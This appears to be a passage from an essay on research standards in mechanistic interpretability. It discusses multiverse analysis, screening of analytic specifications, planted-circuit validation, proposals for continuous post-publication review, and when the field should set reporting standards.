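Critics of multiverse analysis in the social sciences have focused on this question. One is Modrák, who wrote *Multiverse analysis, abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt* (2026). Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) report in *IPMAN* that he reviewed published multiverse analyses and found that about a quarter treated the individual specifications as relatively unimportant and concentrated on the spread of estimates.

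Both charges in his title could apply to circuit research. An analyst who runs every available setting can avoid saying which ones suit her question, although she is probably better placed to judge than her readers. A critic can create doubt by adding poor settings. Suppose a claim holds under eight of ten settings. If the critic adds five variants of a bad method and the claim fails under all five, support falls from 80% to 53%. Starting from the same ten settings, a supporter could raise it to 90% by adding ten near-copies of a favourable method.

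Linde and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind in political science. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in the field were fragile. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications lacked a good justification, and that the estimates became more stable once most of these were removed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that their method let researchers see which assumptions mattered most. That is a reasonable use for a multiverse analysis, but a more modest one than declaring a whole field fragile.

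Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, offer a way to sort analytic options before running anything, by separating those that are equivalent in principle, those that are not, and those where the analyst can't tell. They warn that including poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. For circuits, two random seeds that draw prompts from the same templates are equivalent, and a multiverse should include both. EAP and exact patching are not equivalent, because EAP only approximates exact patching. Zero and resample ablation often measure different things, so pooling them would combine results that need not agree.

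Screening out unjustified specifications can change the verdict of a multiverse analysis. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known multiverses from social science, keeping only specifications consistent with causal assumptions that someone would defend. One verdict of fragility held for the comparison the paper examined. In another multiverse, the instability came from specifications that the assumptions didn't justify, and in the third, the verdict reversed. Similar screening could move Mahale's results in either direction.

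Mahale took every option from published software, which stopped him from inventing odd settings, but a setting that appears in a library may still be unsuitable for a particular claim. He cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that researchers can inflate two of his four evaluation metrics without changing the model's predictions or the explanations. One of them, comprehensiveness, supplied about half of the specifications he kept.

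Someone other than the author could list the specifications. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), an AI agent that did not write the original paper proposes them, and a rubric screens out invalid ones. In one case, the sample used in the original paper failed the rubric. Using an outside agent removes one conflict of interest, but someone still has to write the rubric, and a language model may be biased toward the methods that appear most often in its training data. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) instead recommends that the original authors run a multiverse, preferably a preregistered one, so that a critic doesn't run it later and present it as the final verdict.

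Circuit researchers have an advantage over political scientists because they can build networks whose mechanism they know. They could test each proposed specification on a set of these planted circuits and exclude any specification that fails to recover the circuits under the matching ablation. They could also require every circuit to do the task better than chance. These checks wouldn't settle every dispute, since planted circuits may be too easy to recover, but a critic and an author could agree on the checks before either knew the result.

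The most common result in a multiverse may be wrong, however the list of specifications is made. Linde and colleagues stress that it is no more likely to be correct than any other result. If 90% of published methods share a flaw, 90% of specifications may repeat the same error. Mahale's rule is therefore more useful for rejecting claims than for supporting them. If two analysts can't agree, a regulator has little to rely on, but agreement wouldn't show that they had found the right mechanism.

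### Continuous public review

At the ACL conference in July 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed continuing to review papers after publication. Peer reviewers usually see a paper once, before most other researchers have tried to use it.

The proposal has three parts. The first is a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts, small corrections and unfinished results, linked to the claims they concern. The second is a set of guidelines that users would develop from what they learned there. Anyone could propose a guideline, such as a particular test for circuits, and others would post evidence for or against it. The third is a system that would trace what each claim depends on, down to a particular plot or experiment, and alert people when one of those supports failed.

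Lan and colleagues give the example of a forum comment in which a researcher reported testing the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing. This method replaces activations with ones that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, and the researcher was unsure how to interpret that. The result was too small for a paper, but anyone who relied on the circuit would have wanted to know about it.

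Tracing dependencies could be especially useful for reference circuits. Researchers have scored algorithms against the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, but Shi and colleagues found unnecessary edges in both. If there had been a record of which studies used these circuits, the researchers could have been warned and rescored their algorithms. At present, readers have to notice the connection themselves.

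The least convincing part of Lan and colleagues' proposal is using software to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, given the claims it depends on. Suppose a claim needs five assumptions and reviewers give each a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all five hold is 59% if the assumptions are independent, but 90% if they are either all right or all wrong. The reviewers' 90% figures would be guesses, and they would rarely know how the assumptions are related, so a precise score could look much better founded than it is. Lan and colleagues say that people should treat such scores only as suggestions.

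Biology and medicine have precedents for such standards. MIAME, published in 2001, lists the minimum information that biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat it. Medical researchers use GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is. The reporting table above resembles MIAME because it covers what the analyst did without prescribing a method. A GRADE for circuits would be harder to write because researchers would need to agree on which kinds of evidence are strongest, and they still disagree about something as basic as what to put in place of a removed attention head.

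The platform's biggest practical problem is recruitment, since Lan and colleagues admit that it depends on active users and that they have not yet gathered any. They hope that public profiles would let researchers earn credit for reviews and replications, much as programmers do for contributions to shared code. That might work if employers valued the credit. Otherwise, the platform could attract many comments on famous circuits and hardly any on ordinary ones, which already get the least checking.

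Lan and colleagues also warn that a study could pass a checklist and give readers "a false sense of rigor". Researchers could fill in every line of the reporting table and still use a corruption that leaves the important information untouched. Lan and colleagues therefore want guidelines to be short, open to change, and only one consideration among many. They add that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested it in practice.

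### How early to set standards

Mechanistic interpretability is young enough that a rule about methods could easily turn out to be wrong. A standard set in 2022 might have required random noise as the corruption, following Meng and colleagues' prominent study of factual recall. A year later, Zhang and Nanda found evidence that noise can disrupt an attention head's normal behaviour. A 2023 rule requiring resample ablation might have made it harder to publish optimal ablation in 2024. Lan and colleagues accept that the field benefited from starting without formal rules, and say that exploration should be normal while good practice remains unclear.

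Supporters of common standards argue that researchers now have enough experience to start setting them. The mix of ablation procedures that Miller and colleagues found also shows the harm in waiting, since each year without common reporting adds papers whose numbers can't be compared.

The historical examples are mainly evidence against early rules about which method to use. A 2022 rule requiring authors to state the replacement value, the token positions and the order of averaging would not have ruled out any method, and it would have made later comparisons much easier. It would also have remained useful as the preferred methods changed. Disclosure takes time, which matters in a field where students and volunteers do useful work with few resources, so there is a case for generating as much of it as possible from the code.

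The requirements could also depend on how the author wants readers to use the result. Someone who posts an interesting attention head on a forum only needs to say that she was exploring and how widely she looked. A company that cites a circuit to a regulator should have to show that another analyst would reach the same conclusion.

Researchers could test the standards before journals make them compulsory. They could give 20 teams the same model with a planted circuit and ask half of them to use the reporting table and a fixed plan. If those teams found more of the true edges than the other half, or described the circuit more consistently, journals would have a reason to require the extra work. If their papers were longer but no better on either measure, the table would need changing.
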